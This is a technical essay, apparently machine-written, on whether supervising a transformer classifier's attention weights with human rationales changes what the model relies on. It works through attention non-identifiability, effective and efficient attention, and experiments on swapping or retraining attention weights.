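# Why supervising attention over contextualized token representations may not constrain what a transformer computes

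## Supervised attention and the claim about it

Attention supervision, or attention regularisation, is a method for training text classifiers, programs that assign a label to a text, such as "positive" to a film review or "hate speech" to a post. The classifiers discussed here are transformers, neural networks that use numbers called attention weights to determine how much each part of a text contributes to each step of the computation. Annotators first mark the words in each training text that justify its label. The classifier is then trained both to predict the correct label and to place more attention weight on the marked words.

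Supervised attention is meant to make the classifier base its decisions on those words. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, describe the goal as a model that relies on cues like the ones people would use, and therefore copes better with new kinds of text and depends less on accidental regularities in its training data. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) applies the method to offensive posts and describes the resulting explanations as plausible and faithful. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) re-implements that approach with several ways of representing labels and annotations. Because of what attention weights do inside a transformer, other researchers doubt that the method changes what a classifier bases its decisions on.

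### How a transformer encoder classifies a text

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. *BERT* (Devlin et al., 2018) took the encoder, the half that reads the input, and trained it on large amounts of unlabelled text so that others could adapt it to a task with comparatively few labelled examples. Much of the work on attention supervision uses BERT or a close relative. BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two original versions, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters.

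For example, a tokeniser splits the review "great film !", labelled "positive", into three tokens. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 30,000 entries in BERT. BERT puts a special token, [CLS], in front of every text and also adds a separator token, which this example omits. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base, that encodes which token it is and its position in the text.

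Every layer updates all of these vectors. The first part of a layer consists of attention heads, 12 of them in BERT-base. Within a head, three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. To update the [CLS] position, the head takes the dot product of the [CLS] query with the key at every position and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the key. This gives one score per position. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their total, which produces attention weights that are non-negative and sum to one. If we ignore the weight of [CLS] on itself, scores of 2, 0 and 1 for "great", "film" and "!" give weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The head's output at [CLS] is then 0.67 times the value vector of "great", plus 0.09 times that of "film", plus 0.24 times that of "!".

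The same happens at every position at once. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and d for the length of a key,

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), head output = AV.

The matrix A has one row and one column per position. Each row holds the weights that one token, such as [CLS], gives to all positions.

Each head has its own learned matrices and therefore its own weights. The layer joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by one more matrix, which gives the attention output. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Apart from a normalisation step that rescales the vectors after each addition, the update at a position is

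new vector = input + attention output + feed-forward output.

The first term is the residual connection, through which the layer adds its results to its input instead of replacing it. Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information from one position to another.

After the first layer, the vector at "great" also depends on "film" and "!", which makes it a contextualized representation. BERT's designers deliberately chose a training task that makes each representation draw on the words to its left and right.

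The classifier reads only the final vector at [CLS]. It multiplies this vector by a weight matrix and applies a softmax to get a probability for each label, so the vector must carry everything the decision needs from the whole text, as *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) points out. Devlin and colleagues note that the vector doesn't meaningfully summarize a sentence before fine-tuning, which continues training the model on labelled examples. Attention supervision usually targets [CLS] partly for this reason, since researchers expect its attention weights to change most during fine-tuning.

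### Rationales, plausibility and reliance

A human rationale is the set of words in a text that an annotator marked as the reason for its label. For "great film !" it is "great". DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets with such annotations, from film reviews to reports of clinical trials. They point out that a rationale should be sufficient for the label but need not contain all the evidence for it, so an unmarked word may still be a perfectly good reason. The share of marked words also varies a great deal. In the datasets that Herrewijnen and colleagues use, an average film review from the IMDb collection has 489 tokens, 33 of them in the rationale, while an average snippet from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) has 22 tokens, 10 of them in the rationale. (The SST rationales come from a heuristic algorithm rather than from annotators who marked reasons,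 a detail that matters when a paper speaks of human rationales.)

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the prediction. Both terms can be defined more narrowly for attention weights and rationales. Plausibility is then agreement with what people regard as the reason for the prediction, and faithfulness is agreement with the model's reliance. Reliance is the degree to which the prediction depends on a given part of the input, whatever the explanation shows.

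Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a spurious cue in IMDb reviews, one that predicts the label without being a reason for it. They sampled 500 reviews and altered a quarter, half or three quarters of them. In the positive ones they replaced all full stops and question marks with "!", and in the negative ones they replaced all full stops and exclamation marks with "?". Suppose that a model trained on such data gives "great" nearly all of its attention weight in "great film !", but its prediction flips to negative when "?" replaces "!". The model relies on the punctuation, so its attention weights are plausible but unfaithful.

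Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but nothing in its training guarantees that they are faithful. They add that people cannot supervise faithfulness at all, because nobody knows the model's reasoning process well enough to annotate it. The same applies to attention supervision. An annotator who marks "great" records why a person would call the review positive, which gives no information about what the network used. A loss built on that annotation therefore rewards plausibility and can improve faithfulness only indirectly.

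In 2019, DeYoung and colleagues stated that agreement with human rationales does not establish whether a model relied on them, and called how to measure faithfulness an open question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes it as an open problem, noting that researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and that the results vary across tasks and models.

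### The training objective

Attention supervision adds a second term to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L = L_cls + λ L_expl.

L_cls is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. L_expl measures how far the attention weights are from the rationale, and λ, which the researcher chooses, sets how much this distance counts. Papers mostly measure the distance with squared error, absolute error or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Training uses the rationales, but at test time the model receives only the text.

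A rationale is a row of ones and zeros, but attention weights sum to one, so the rationale first has to become a distribution. One option is to divide by the number of marked tokens. If only "great" is marked in "great film !", the target is 1, 0, 0. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) does this for attention. The other option is to apply a softmax to the ones and zeros, as Herrewijnen and colleagues do, which gives 0.58, 0.21, 0.21.

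This choice has large effects on long texts. For an IMDb review of average length, with 33 marked tokens out of 489, the softmax target puts about 16 per cent of the weight on the rationale. Uniform attention would put 7 per cent there. A model that matches such a target exactly still gives most of its attention to unmarked words, although each marked word gets more than each unmarked one.

The size of λ must be chosen with similar care. Herrewijnen and colleagues computed L_expl for an untrained BERT on IMDb reviews and obtained 0.084 with the KL divergence but only 0.0000008 with mean squared error. A classifier that guesses between two labels has a classification loss of about 0.69. With squared error and λ = 1, the attention term would make up roughly a millionth of the total loss and could have almost no effect on training. They therefore rescale the term before tuning λ.

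Researchers must also choose which attention weights to supervise. BERT-base has 144 heads, each with a full matrix of weights. Most studies supervise only the [CLS] row, and many use only the last layer. Ferreira and colleagues average this row over the heads of the last layer, as do Herrewijnen and colleagues in their main experiments. Other researchers supervise a few heads in every layer, or all heads in all layers. The 2025 work on hate speech compares layers and heads before choosing one. It applies the attention loss only to posts that have an offensive or hateful label and a rationale, since harmless posts have no marked words. *Disagreeing Rationales* also tries averaging all rows of a head instead of using the [CLS] row.

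If supervision is to work through a single attention row, the [CLS] row of the last layer is the natural choice. The classifier takes only the final [CLS] vector as input, so the other rows of that layer have no effect on the prediction, and the [CLS] row is the last place where content from other positions can enter that vector.

### Weights over positions, hopes about words

The attention loss constrains weights over positions, in the hope of controlling which words the model uses. In the first layer, weighting a position amounts to weighting its word, because the vector at the position of "great" encodes only that token and its place. This no longer holds in the last layer of BERT-base, where the vector has already passed through eleven layers, each of which may have added information from "film" and "!". A weight of 1 on the position of "great" therefore determines which value vector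 enters the sum, but not what that vector contains.

DeYoung and colleagues hold that attention weights are in general not faithful explanations, likely because encoders entangle their inputs, which makes it hard to read weights over contextualized representations as weights over words. Supervising attention does not remove this difficulty. L_expl can change the lower layers, since the last layer's attention weights depend on the vectors they produce, but it does not penalise a vector at "great" for carrying information about "!".

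### Three strengths of the claim

The claim against attention supervision is that attention can match the rationale while the model still uses other evidence. This claim has three versions that differ in strength, and each requires a different kind of support.

The weakest version of the claim is that a model can have attention weights that match the rationales and still rely on the input in the same way as it would have without supervision. A proof or a single constructed example is enough to establish this. The arguments for it are that different weights can give the same head output, that the attended vectors already hold information from other tokens, and that the residual connection carries the earlier content of [CLS] past the supervised weights. But possibility alone is a weak criticism. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that it is too easy to disprove the faithfulness of an explanation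 method by counterexample, and that a method can fail in some cases and still be faithful enough to be useful. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree.

A stronger version of the claim is that ordinary training tends to produce such models. The loss function offers some support for this claim about optimisation. Suppose that "!" predicts the label in every training review. A model that uses only the punctuation can then bring L_cls close to zero. If it also places its supervised weights on "great", L_expl is close to zero as well, so minimising the sum of the two creates little pressure to change the model. But a model that relies on "great" may reach an equally low loss, so the loss function alone does not determine which model training will produce. That also depends on where training starts, which solution requires the smaller change to the network, and how reliable the cue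 is.

The third version is empirical. Researchers have trained models with attention supervision and observed that the attention weights changed but the models' reliance on the rationale words did not. Ferreira and colleagues report this for supervision of the last layer. They treat a change in the supervised weights as necessary but not sufficient evidence of greater reliance on rationale words, and they also scored each token's contribution in the same models with other methods. Those scores hardly changed, which they interpret as "hacking" of the loss, meaning that the model lowers the penalty without making the change the penalty was meant to produce. Their experiments cover one pre-trained model and one task, sentiment analysis. Herrewijnen and colleagues used other models and added other tasks, and they also found that scores from an independent method did not follow the attention weights.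 However, when they planted punctuation in reviews as a cue, supervision with human rationales made the models less sensitive to it. This result is compatible with the claim about possibility, but it counts against any version that says supervision never changes what a model uses.

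## Many attention patterns can produce the same head output

The weakest version of the claim needs only a proof that such a model could exist, and one candidate proof comes from the algebra of a single attention head. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed that on a long enough text, infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same head output. The paper calls the weights identifiable if the output determines them uniquely. These are the weights a head computes for one particular text, not the learned matrices it uses to compute them.

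The result suggests that a model could easily satisfy attention supervision by moving its attention weights towards the marked words, without changing the head's output or the rest of its computation. Whether a real model can do this depends on what the proof holds fixed.

### Two sets of weights for one review

Suppose that every value vector has only one entry, and that a head processes "great film !" with the values 1 for "great", 0 for "film" and 2 for "!". Here are two possible sets of weights for [CLS], again ignoring its weight on itself:

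| Weight on "great" | Weight on "film" | Weight on "!" | Output | Output without "!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

On the full text, the output is 0.10 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.0 in one case and 0.90 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.0 in the other. If the annotator marked "great", L_expl is much lower when that word's weight is 0.90 than when it is 0.10, but the rest of the network receives the same number either way.

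Deleting "!" makes the softmax divide by a smaller total. If the scores of the other tokens stay the same, the weights on "great" and "film" grow by the same factor so that they sum to one. The output falls to 0.18 with the punctuation-heavy weights but only to 0.95 with the other weights.

Equal output on one text therefore does not mean equal reliance on its tokens. A model that moved from the upper row of the table to the lower one, with everything else unchanged, would depend much less on the exclamation mark, which is the effect researchers want from attention supervision. So non-identifiability alone doesn't establish even the weakest version of the claim, which requires equal reliance.

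### Counting the free directions

Let n be the number of tokens in the text and E the matrix of vectors that enter the layer, with one row per token. Let d_v be the length of a value vector, also called the head dimension, which is 64 in BERT-base. The head multiplies E by a learned matrix W^V to get its value vectors. A second matrix H, the head's share of the matrix that joins all the heads, turns each result of 64 entries back into a vector of 768 entries. The head's contribution to the layer is then

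AEW^V H = AT, where T = EW^V H.

Each row of T is what one position would contribute if it had a weight of one.

The proof starts from the rank of T, which is the number of rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of any of its factors, and W^V has only d_v columns, so

rank(T) ≤ min(n, d_v).

For a text of 128 tokens, T has 128 rows, of which at most 64 are linearly independent. The head can therefore replace some positions' contributions with combinations of others.

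The left null space of T contains all these exchanges. It is the set of row vectors u for which uT = 0, and its dimension is n − rank(T), so at least n − d_v if the text is longer than d_v. Adding such a vector to a row a of attention weights leaves the output as it was:

(a + u)T = aT + uT = aT.

The new row must still be a valid set of attention weights, so its entries must sum to one and be non-negative. For the sum to stay at one, the entries of u must sum to zero. This adds one linear equation, which removes at most one dimension and leaves at least n − d_v − 1. Softmax weights are always positive, so adding a small enough multiple of u keeps every entry non-negative. The largest permissible multiple is the smallest ratio aᵢ / |uᵢ| among the positions where u is negative. Every smaller positive multiple also gives a valid row, so there are infinitely many such rows.

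For BERT-base this leaves at least 128 − 64 − 1 = 63 free directions at 128 tokens and at least 447 at 512 tokens. There are more if the rank of the value vectors is below 64. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, checked the rank in a one-layer classifier they had trained on IMDb reviews. It rose with the length of the text up to 64 tokens and then stayed at 64, as the bound predicts.

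The example with three tokens and one-entry values has 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 free direction. Moving along it lowers the weight on "great" by two units for every unit added to each of "film" and "!", or does the reverse. Adding 0.80 to the weight on "great" and subtracting 0.40 from each of the other two weights changes one row of the table into the other.

Brunner and colleagues note an exception when one position has all the weight. Suppose "!" has all the weight, which gives an output of 2. No other valid weights can produce 2, because the other tokens have smaller values. A softmax never puts all the weight on one position, but if its weights are sharply concentrated, there can be very little room to change them without changing the output.

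### Effective attention

The proof also leads to a way of removing the part of the attention weights that doesn't affect the output. Brunner and colleagues split each row of weights into a component inside the left null space of T and a component perpendicular to it. They discard the first component and call the second effective attention.

For "great film !", both rows of the table have the same effective attention: 0.2 on "great", 0 on "film" and 0.4 on "!". These weights reproduce the output of 1.0, but they sum to 0.6, and in other cases they can be negative. Brunner and colleagues accept this and suggest that the signs may carry useful information.

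In a comparison on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, BERT's raw and effective attention were identical below 64 tokens, with a correlation of 1, and the correlation fell as the passages grew longer. It fell because longer passages allow more changes to the attention weights that don't affect the head's output. Among changes that keep the weights' sum at one, about half of the dimensions have no effect on the output at 128 tokens (63 of 127), and about 87 per cent have none at 512 tokens (447 of 511).

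The discarded part is concentrated on certain tokens. In the middle layers of BERT, raw attention peaks at [SEP], the separator token, and in the last few layers it peaks at full stops and commas. Both peaks disappeared from the effective attention. Earlier work had suggested that a head attends to [SEP] when it has nothing useful to add, and the null space shows how that can work. When attention is supervised, much of what L_expl penalises may be weight on separators and punctuation, and some of that weight can move to the rationale without changing the head's output.

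*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) tested this on a larger scale. Sun and Marasović trained BERT-base on five language tasks, including sentiment classification and paraphrase detection, and replaced raw attention with effective attention at test time. They found the null space with a singular value decomposition, which breaks the value matrix into perpendicular directions and shows which have no effect. This roughly doubled the evaluation time. On the Microsoft paraphrase corpus (MRPC), the share of heads in which most tokens attend to the same one or two positions, usually delimiters, fell from 31.8 to 13.0 per cent. In the last layer's [CLS] row, [SEP] no longer dominated in most tasks, and nouns, verbs and pronouns gained weight. The weight on [CLS] itself hardly changed, although Brunner and colleagues had seen it vanish in the one passage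 they examined closely.

Part of the shift reported in these figures may come from padding, the filler positions that bring short texts to a common length. BERT masks these positions, so a head cannot move weight there. Sun and Marasović define the length of a text as the maximum input length, but the proof depends on how many tokens can receive weight. The MRPC examples that Brunner and colleagues used average 58 tokens, so in many of them raw and effective attention should be identical.

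Effective attention has a more basic limitation as a measure of reliance. It depends only on the head's output and on T, so it is the same for all weights that give the same output. The two rows of the table have the same effective attention, but their outputs differ by a factor of five once "!" is removed. Effective attention describes what the head passed on for one text and doesn't show how the head would respond to a different one.

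### What the proof leaves open

Many sentence datasets contain texts that are too short for the theorem. SST snippets average 22 tokens, far below the 66 that BERT-base needs before the proof guarantees an alternative attention pattern. The average IMDb review has 489 tokens, which leaves at least 424 independent directions in which the attention weights can change without changing the head's output. If non-identifiability were the main reason attention supervision fails, supervision should fail on long reviews and work on short snippets.

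A prediction can also stay the same when the head's output changes. A classifier with two labels computes its probability from the difference between their scores. The weights of one head in the last layer have n − 1 degrees of freedom, because they sum to one, and holding that difference constant normally removes only one more. For a snippet of 22 tokens, the weights could still vary in 20 dimensions without affecting the probability. The one-entry values in the example can illustrate this case if each is read as the token's effect on the score for "positive". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes non-uniqueness in this looser sense, in which different attention distributions lead to identical or nearly identical predictions. This looser sense applies to short texts too, but it allows changes in the head's output that could affect later layers and might matter on another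 input.

Even when other attention weights give the same output, the weights that the annotators want may not be among them. Suppose that the value of "great" is 1.5 instead of 1. The punctuation-heavy weights now give an output of 1.05, and "great" can have a weight of at most 0.70 at that output, with the remaining 0.30 on "film". A rationale target of 1, 0, 0 is therefore impossible unless the output changes. In the average IMDb review, 33 marked tokens would have to share all the weight while satisfying 65 equations, 64 for the output and one for the sum. In general, no such weights exist. A target that fixes the weight of every token is even harder to match. The weights can still move partway towards the rationale, but Brunner and colleagues prove only that alternatives exist and don't measure how far the weights can move.

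All of this takes T as given, whereas training changes it. That makes the theorem a poor description of what happens during attention supervision, though it doesn't necessarily help the defenders of the method. Suppose that training moves the weights in the example to 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and at the same time changes the values to 1 for "great", −14.5 for "film" and 16.5 for "!". The results are as follows, with the original head for comparison:

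| Text | Weights 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 with the original values | Weights 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 with the changed values |
|---|---|---|
| "great film !" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| without "!" | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| without "film" | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| without "great" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The head now has 90 per cent of its weight on the rationale and responds to the loss of any one token just as it did before, because large values make up for the small weights. This example supports the weakest version of the claim much better than the theorem does, since it preserves the response to single deletions as well as the output. But it was constructed for one short text, and pre-trained value vectors would have to change a great deal to produce such numbers. The two heads would also give different outputs (2 against 16.5) if only "!" were left in the text. Sun and Marasović mention a diagnostic from Kobayashi and colleagues that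 would reveal this kind of compensation by measuring the length of each value vector after multiplying it by its attention weight.

The theorem implies that L_cls is constant along the free directions as long as T stays the same. If moving along one of them lowers L_expl, training can reduce this penalty without losing accuracy. The theorem doesn't show that training will do so. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) discusses a task that two heads can solve either by attending to one position each or by both attending to both positions. Training consistently produced heads that attend to separate positions, although the mixed solution fits the task equally well. Experiments are needed to determine which solution a text classifier reaches. Several studies have changed the weights of trained models or retrained models to have different weights, mostly in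 architectures simpler than BERT.

### Which weights a head can compute

Brunner and colleagues ask which weights would give the same output once they enter the sum, but not whether the queries and keys could produce those weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this a gap in the proof. A key in BERT-base has 64 entries, so the matrix of scores QKᵀ has a rank of at most 64. Taking the logarithm of a matrix of attention weights recovers the scores, up to a constant for each row. For an arbitrary alternative matrix over n tokens, the recovered scores can have a rank as high as n − 1. The head cannot produce scores of that rank when n is above 65, the same range in which the proof guarantees alternatives.

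Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues had already proved a related limit in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020). If the token vectors and the keys have at least as many entries as the text has tokens, and the token vectors are linearly independent, suitable query and key matrices can produce any pattern of positive weights on that text. With fewer entries, some patterns are impossible. Their counterexample has two tokens with one-entry vectors, 1 and 0. The query of the token with vector 0 is always 0, so it scores both tokens equally and must give each a weight of 0.5.

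Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how much the limit matters in practice by taking IMDb reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and building 1,000 alternative weight matrices for each. They formed random combinations of the free directions and scaled them to keep the weights valid. All the resulting score matrices had full rank, which is higher than a head with 64-entry keys can produce. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof implied, and that shorter keys make them more so.

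The experiment is weaker than it looks because matrices built from random combinations almost always have full rank, so the sample would probably have contained no low-rank alternatives even if infinitely many existed. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that such alternatives exist for the scores before the softmax. They claim only greater identifiability, not uniqueness, for the weights after the softmax.

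The limit also applies to the whole matrix of weights, while attention supervision usually targets a single row. In the last layer, the head computes a 768-entry vector from [CLS] with its query and key matrices, and the score [CLS] gives to a position is the dot product of this vector with the vector at that position. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so their vectors can be linearly independent. If they are, then for any desired list of scores, some 768-entry vector produces it, and query and key matrices of rank one are enough to compute that vector from [CLS]. The other rows of the attention matrix would change too, but in the last layer they don't affect the prediction. On a single text, then, the length of the keys does little to prevent the [CLS] row from matching a rationale.

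The restriction is more serious across a whole training set, because a head uses the same query and key matrices for every text. In one BERT-base head, these matrices have about 98,000 entries in total. The IMDb training set has 25,000 reviews, so at 489 tokens each the head would have to produce about 12 million [CLS] weights. It therefore has to learn a general rule for picking out marked words, perhaps with the help of changes in the lower layers, instead of choosing a convenient alternative pattern for each review independently.

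In *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, Konda (2026) studies stacks of single attention heads without residual connections or feed-forward networks. He proves that if two such networks with softmax attention give the same output on every possible input, then apart from special cases they also compute the same attention scores. Outside those cases, supervision that changes the attention weights must change the network's output on some text, but it does not necessarily make the network rely more on the rationale. The change may also be very hard to detect. Near an input of zero, the last layer's scores affect only terms of degree 3 and higher in a one-layer stack, and degree 55 and higher in a four-layer stack. The theorem does not apply to BERT, which adds the outputs of several heads together and has residual connections.

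Bhardwaj and colleagues also propose two changes to the architecture so that the output determines the weights. The simpler one shortens the keys, which narrows the choice of alternative weights. The other lengthens the value vectors from 64 entries to 512, the full size of the token vectors in their model, and adds the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. In theory, this second change makes the weights unique for texts of up to 512 tokens. In the trained model, free directions appeared at about 380 tokens, which they attribute to words with related meanings, whose vectors are more likely to be combinations of one another.

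Neither change harmed accuracy on the ten text classification datasets that Bhardwaj and colleagues used. With 64-entry keys, the standard model classified 80.3 per cent of IMDb reviews correctly and the version with longer values 87.7 per cent. With one-entry keys, the figures were 88.4 and 88.8 per cent. These were one-layer encoders with randomly initialised word vectors, so the results don't show how the change would affect a pre-trained model's accuracy. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test whether attention supervision works better in the modified encoders. Unique weights would prevent a head from changing its attention to match the rationale while keeping both its value vectors and its output the same, but training could still change the values, as in the second table.

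### Efficient attention

In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) try to restore uniqueness without changing the model. They object that effective attention is hard to interpret because its weights need not be positive or sum to one. They propose a different projection, efficient attention, which removes only those changes that preserve both the output and the sum of the weights. All valid weights with the same output then share one set of efficient weights, which sums to one. With T fixed, different sets of efficient weights always produce different outputs. Naim and Asher argue that this allows counterfactual explanations of the form "if the attention had been different, the output would have been different".

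They also claim that efficient weights are never negative, which would make them a true probability distribution. This is incorrect. With the original values of 1, 0 and 2, and weights of 0.01 on "great", 0.01 on "film" and 0.98 on "!", the efficient weights are about 0.33, −0.15 and 0.82. These sum to one and reproduce the output of 1.97, but one is negative. The proof's induction step from n to n + 1 tokens sets one token aside and applies the result for n tokens to the rest, but the remaining weights no longer sum to one.

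The experiments used sentiment, news and newsgroup datasets and models with a single attention layer between an encoder and a decoder, not full transformers. Replacing the raw weights with efficient ones left the predictions almost unchanged, as the algebra implies. Naim and Asher also compared pairs of raw weights that differed but led to similar predictions, and describe the differences between the efficient versions of each pair as negligible. But by another measure in the paper, which runs from 0 to 1, the efficient versions differed by 0.33 on IMDb, 0.29 on SST and 0.15 on AG News. Similar predictions evidently don't require the same efficient attention, just as they don't require the same head output.

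Naim and Asher report that efficient weights tend to be fairly uniform in classification tasks. In the running example, which is an extreme case, both rows of the first table have efficient weights of one third on each token, so the projection removes the entire difference between raw weights of 0.10 and 0.90 on "great". With the example's value vectors, the efficient weight of "great" is one third whatever the raw weights are. A loss that penalised the distance between efficient attention and the rationale could therefore raise that weight only by changing the value vectors, not by redistributing attention.

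## Experiments that swap or retrain attention weights

Most experiments that change a classifier's attention weights and record the effect on its predictions come from a 2019 dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that the weights largely fail to explain decisions, and suggested that tying them to human rationales might fix this. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists guided training among the changes to attention that their critique inspired.

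The classifiers in the dispute were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a running state. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), the most common kind in these papers, reads the text in both directions and joins the two states at each position, so the vector at "great" in "great film !" can carry information about "!". A single attention layer then gives each position one weight and passes the weighted sum of the vectors straight to the final classifier. There is only one set of attention weights to examine, and no residual connection carries information past the attention layer.

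### Replacing the weights of a trained model

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They trained BiLSTM classifiers on seven datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, and also trained models for question answering and natural language inference. They then held each trained model's vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the positions of a text 100 times. For one negative film review, the model gave "waste" a high weight and predicted "positive" with a probability of 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

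Jain and Wallace also searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the predicted probability by at most 0.01. For the same review, the weights they found emphasized "was" instead of "waste". They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different tokens. For many texts, the divergence was close to this maximum. The main exception was discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in each summary are strong evidence for the diagnosis.

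These results don't depend on the null-space proof, since the output may change slightly and many of the texts are short. A BiLSTM can make the attention weights almost irrelevant in another way. Suppose it spreads the evidence in "great film !" so evenly that each of the three vectors would contribute 1.0 to the score for "positive" if it received all the weight. Any set of weights then gives an output of 1.0. If the BiLSTM spreads the evidence just as evenly when a word is missing, the weights also don't affect which words the model relies on. Moving all the weight to "great" would reduce the attention loss to zero without changing how much the model relies on each word.

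Jain and Wallace found indirect support for this explanation when they compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. A gradient score measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and a leave-one-out score measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. They measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. On IMDb reviews, the average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 for the BiLSTM and about 0.65 for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. On posts about baseball and hockey, the correlation was about 0.1 for the BiLSTM and again about 0.65 for the simpler model.

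The mathematics shows why context matters here. Let h_s be the vector at position s, α_s its attention weight, x_t the input vector of word t and θ the classifier's weights. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights constant when they computed gradients, so the response of the score to a change in word t is

Σ_s α_s θ · ∂h_s/∂x_t.

If the model processes each word separately, h_s depends only on word s, and the sum reduces to the single term α_t θ · ∂h_t/∂x_t. A higher attention weight then increases the word's gradient score. In a BiLSTM, a change in one word can affect the vectors at all positions, so a word with almost no attention weight can still strongly affect the output through the vectors at other positions.

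Leave-one-out scores showed the same contrast: their correlation with attention was about 0.375 higher on average for the simpler model. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither measure is a ground truth and that large numbers of irrelevant words can lower Kendall's τ. But such noise should also weaken the correlation between gradient and leave-one-out scores, and these agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either.

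### Removing the highest weights

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested whether attention weights at least rank the vectors that enter the attention layer by importance. Serrano and Smith set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and reran the classification layer. Their models chose among five or ten labels to classify Yahoo Answers questions by topic or predict the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models applied one attention layer to all the words, while others first combined the words of each sentence and then applied a final attention layer to the sentences.

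In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision in only 9 to 14 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset. This is a small effect given that most of the texts had few sentences, although removing a random sentence changed the decision even less often. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence may be spread over a document, so that any of several sentences is enough to classify it.

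They then removed vectors one after another until the decision changed. If attention weights identify the important vectors, removing the highest-weighted vectors first should change the decision after few removals. Ordering the vectors by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often took fewer. In every model whose encoder mixed information between positions, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models with a recurrent encoder and attention over words, the decision often stayed the same even after a very large share of the tokens had been removed.

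Serrano and Smith also varied the encoder. A convolutional encoder, which lets each vector draw on only two neighbours on either side, made decisions change much sooner. Without any encoder they changed sooner still, and attention generally ranked the vectors about as well as gradients or better. The models with attention over words lost only 3 to 6 percentage points of accuracy without an encoder. Since the attention mechanism stayed the same, this comparison is good evidence that mixing information between positions weakens the connection between attention and the decision. But random removals also changed decisions sooner without an encoder, which suggests that these models' decisions were more fragile and that this may explain part of the effect.

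Removing a vector from the attention layer also differs from deleting a word from the text, because the encoder may already have copied evidence from that word to other positions. The experiment therefore shows that a model can do without particular positions, but not that it can do without the words there.

### Weights that training can reach

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the model that computes them. An attention layer learns its parameters together with the rest of the network, and no one had shown that any parameters would produce the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had also searched for substitute weights separately for each text, which allows far more freedom than a model has, since it must use the same parameters for all texts. They had conceded that the substitute weights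 might be unlikely under the attention layer's parameters.

This objection also matters for attention supervision. A successful swap after training shows that the output can stay nearly the same under different attention weights when the rest of the model is fixed. Supervision changes the whole network, so the question is whether training can make the weights match the rationales while the model still relies on the same evidence as before. A successful swap doesn't prove that training can do this, and training may still succeed where a swap fails because it can adapt the encoder to the new weights.

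*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) shows how much a model can adapt to equal attention weights when it is trained with them. Its recurrent model classified 90.7 per cent of IMDb reviews correctly. Giving every position the same weight after training reduced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, but a model trained with equal weights from the start lost only 0.8. On Yelp reviews, the losses were 6.3 and 0.5 points, while on SST both were about 1 point. Shuffling the trained weights reduced IMDb accuracy by 5.1 points, so swaps that barely affect many individual predictions can still cause a noticeable number of errors.

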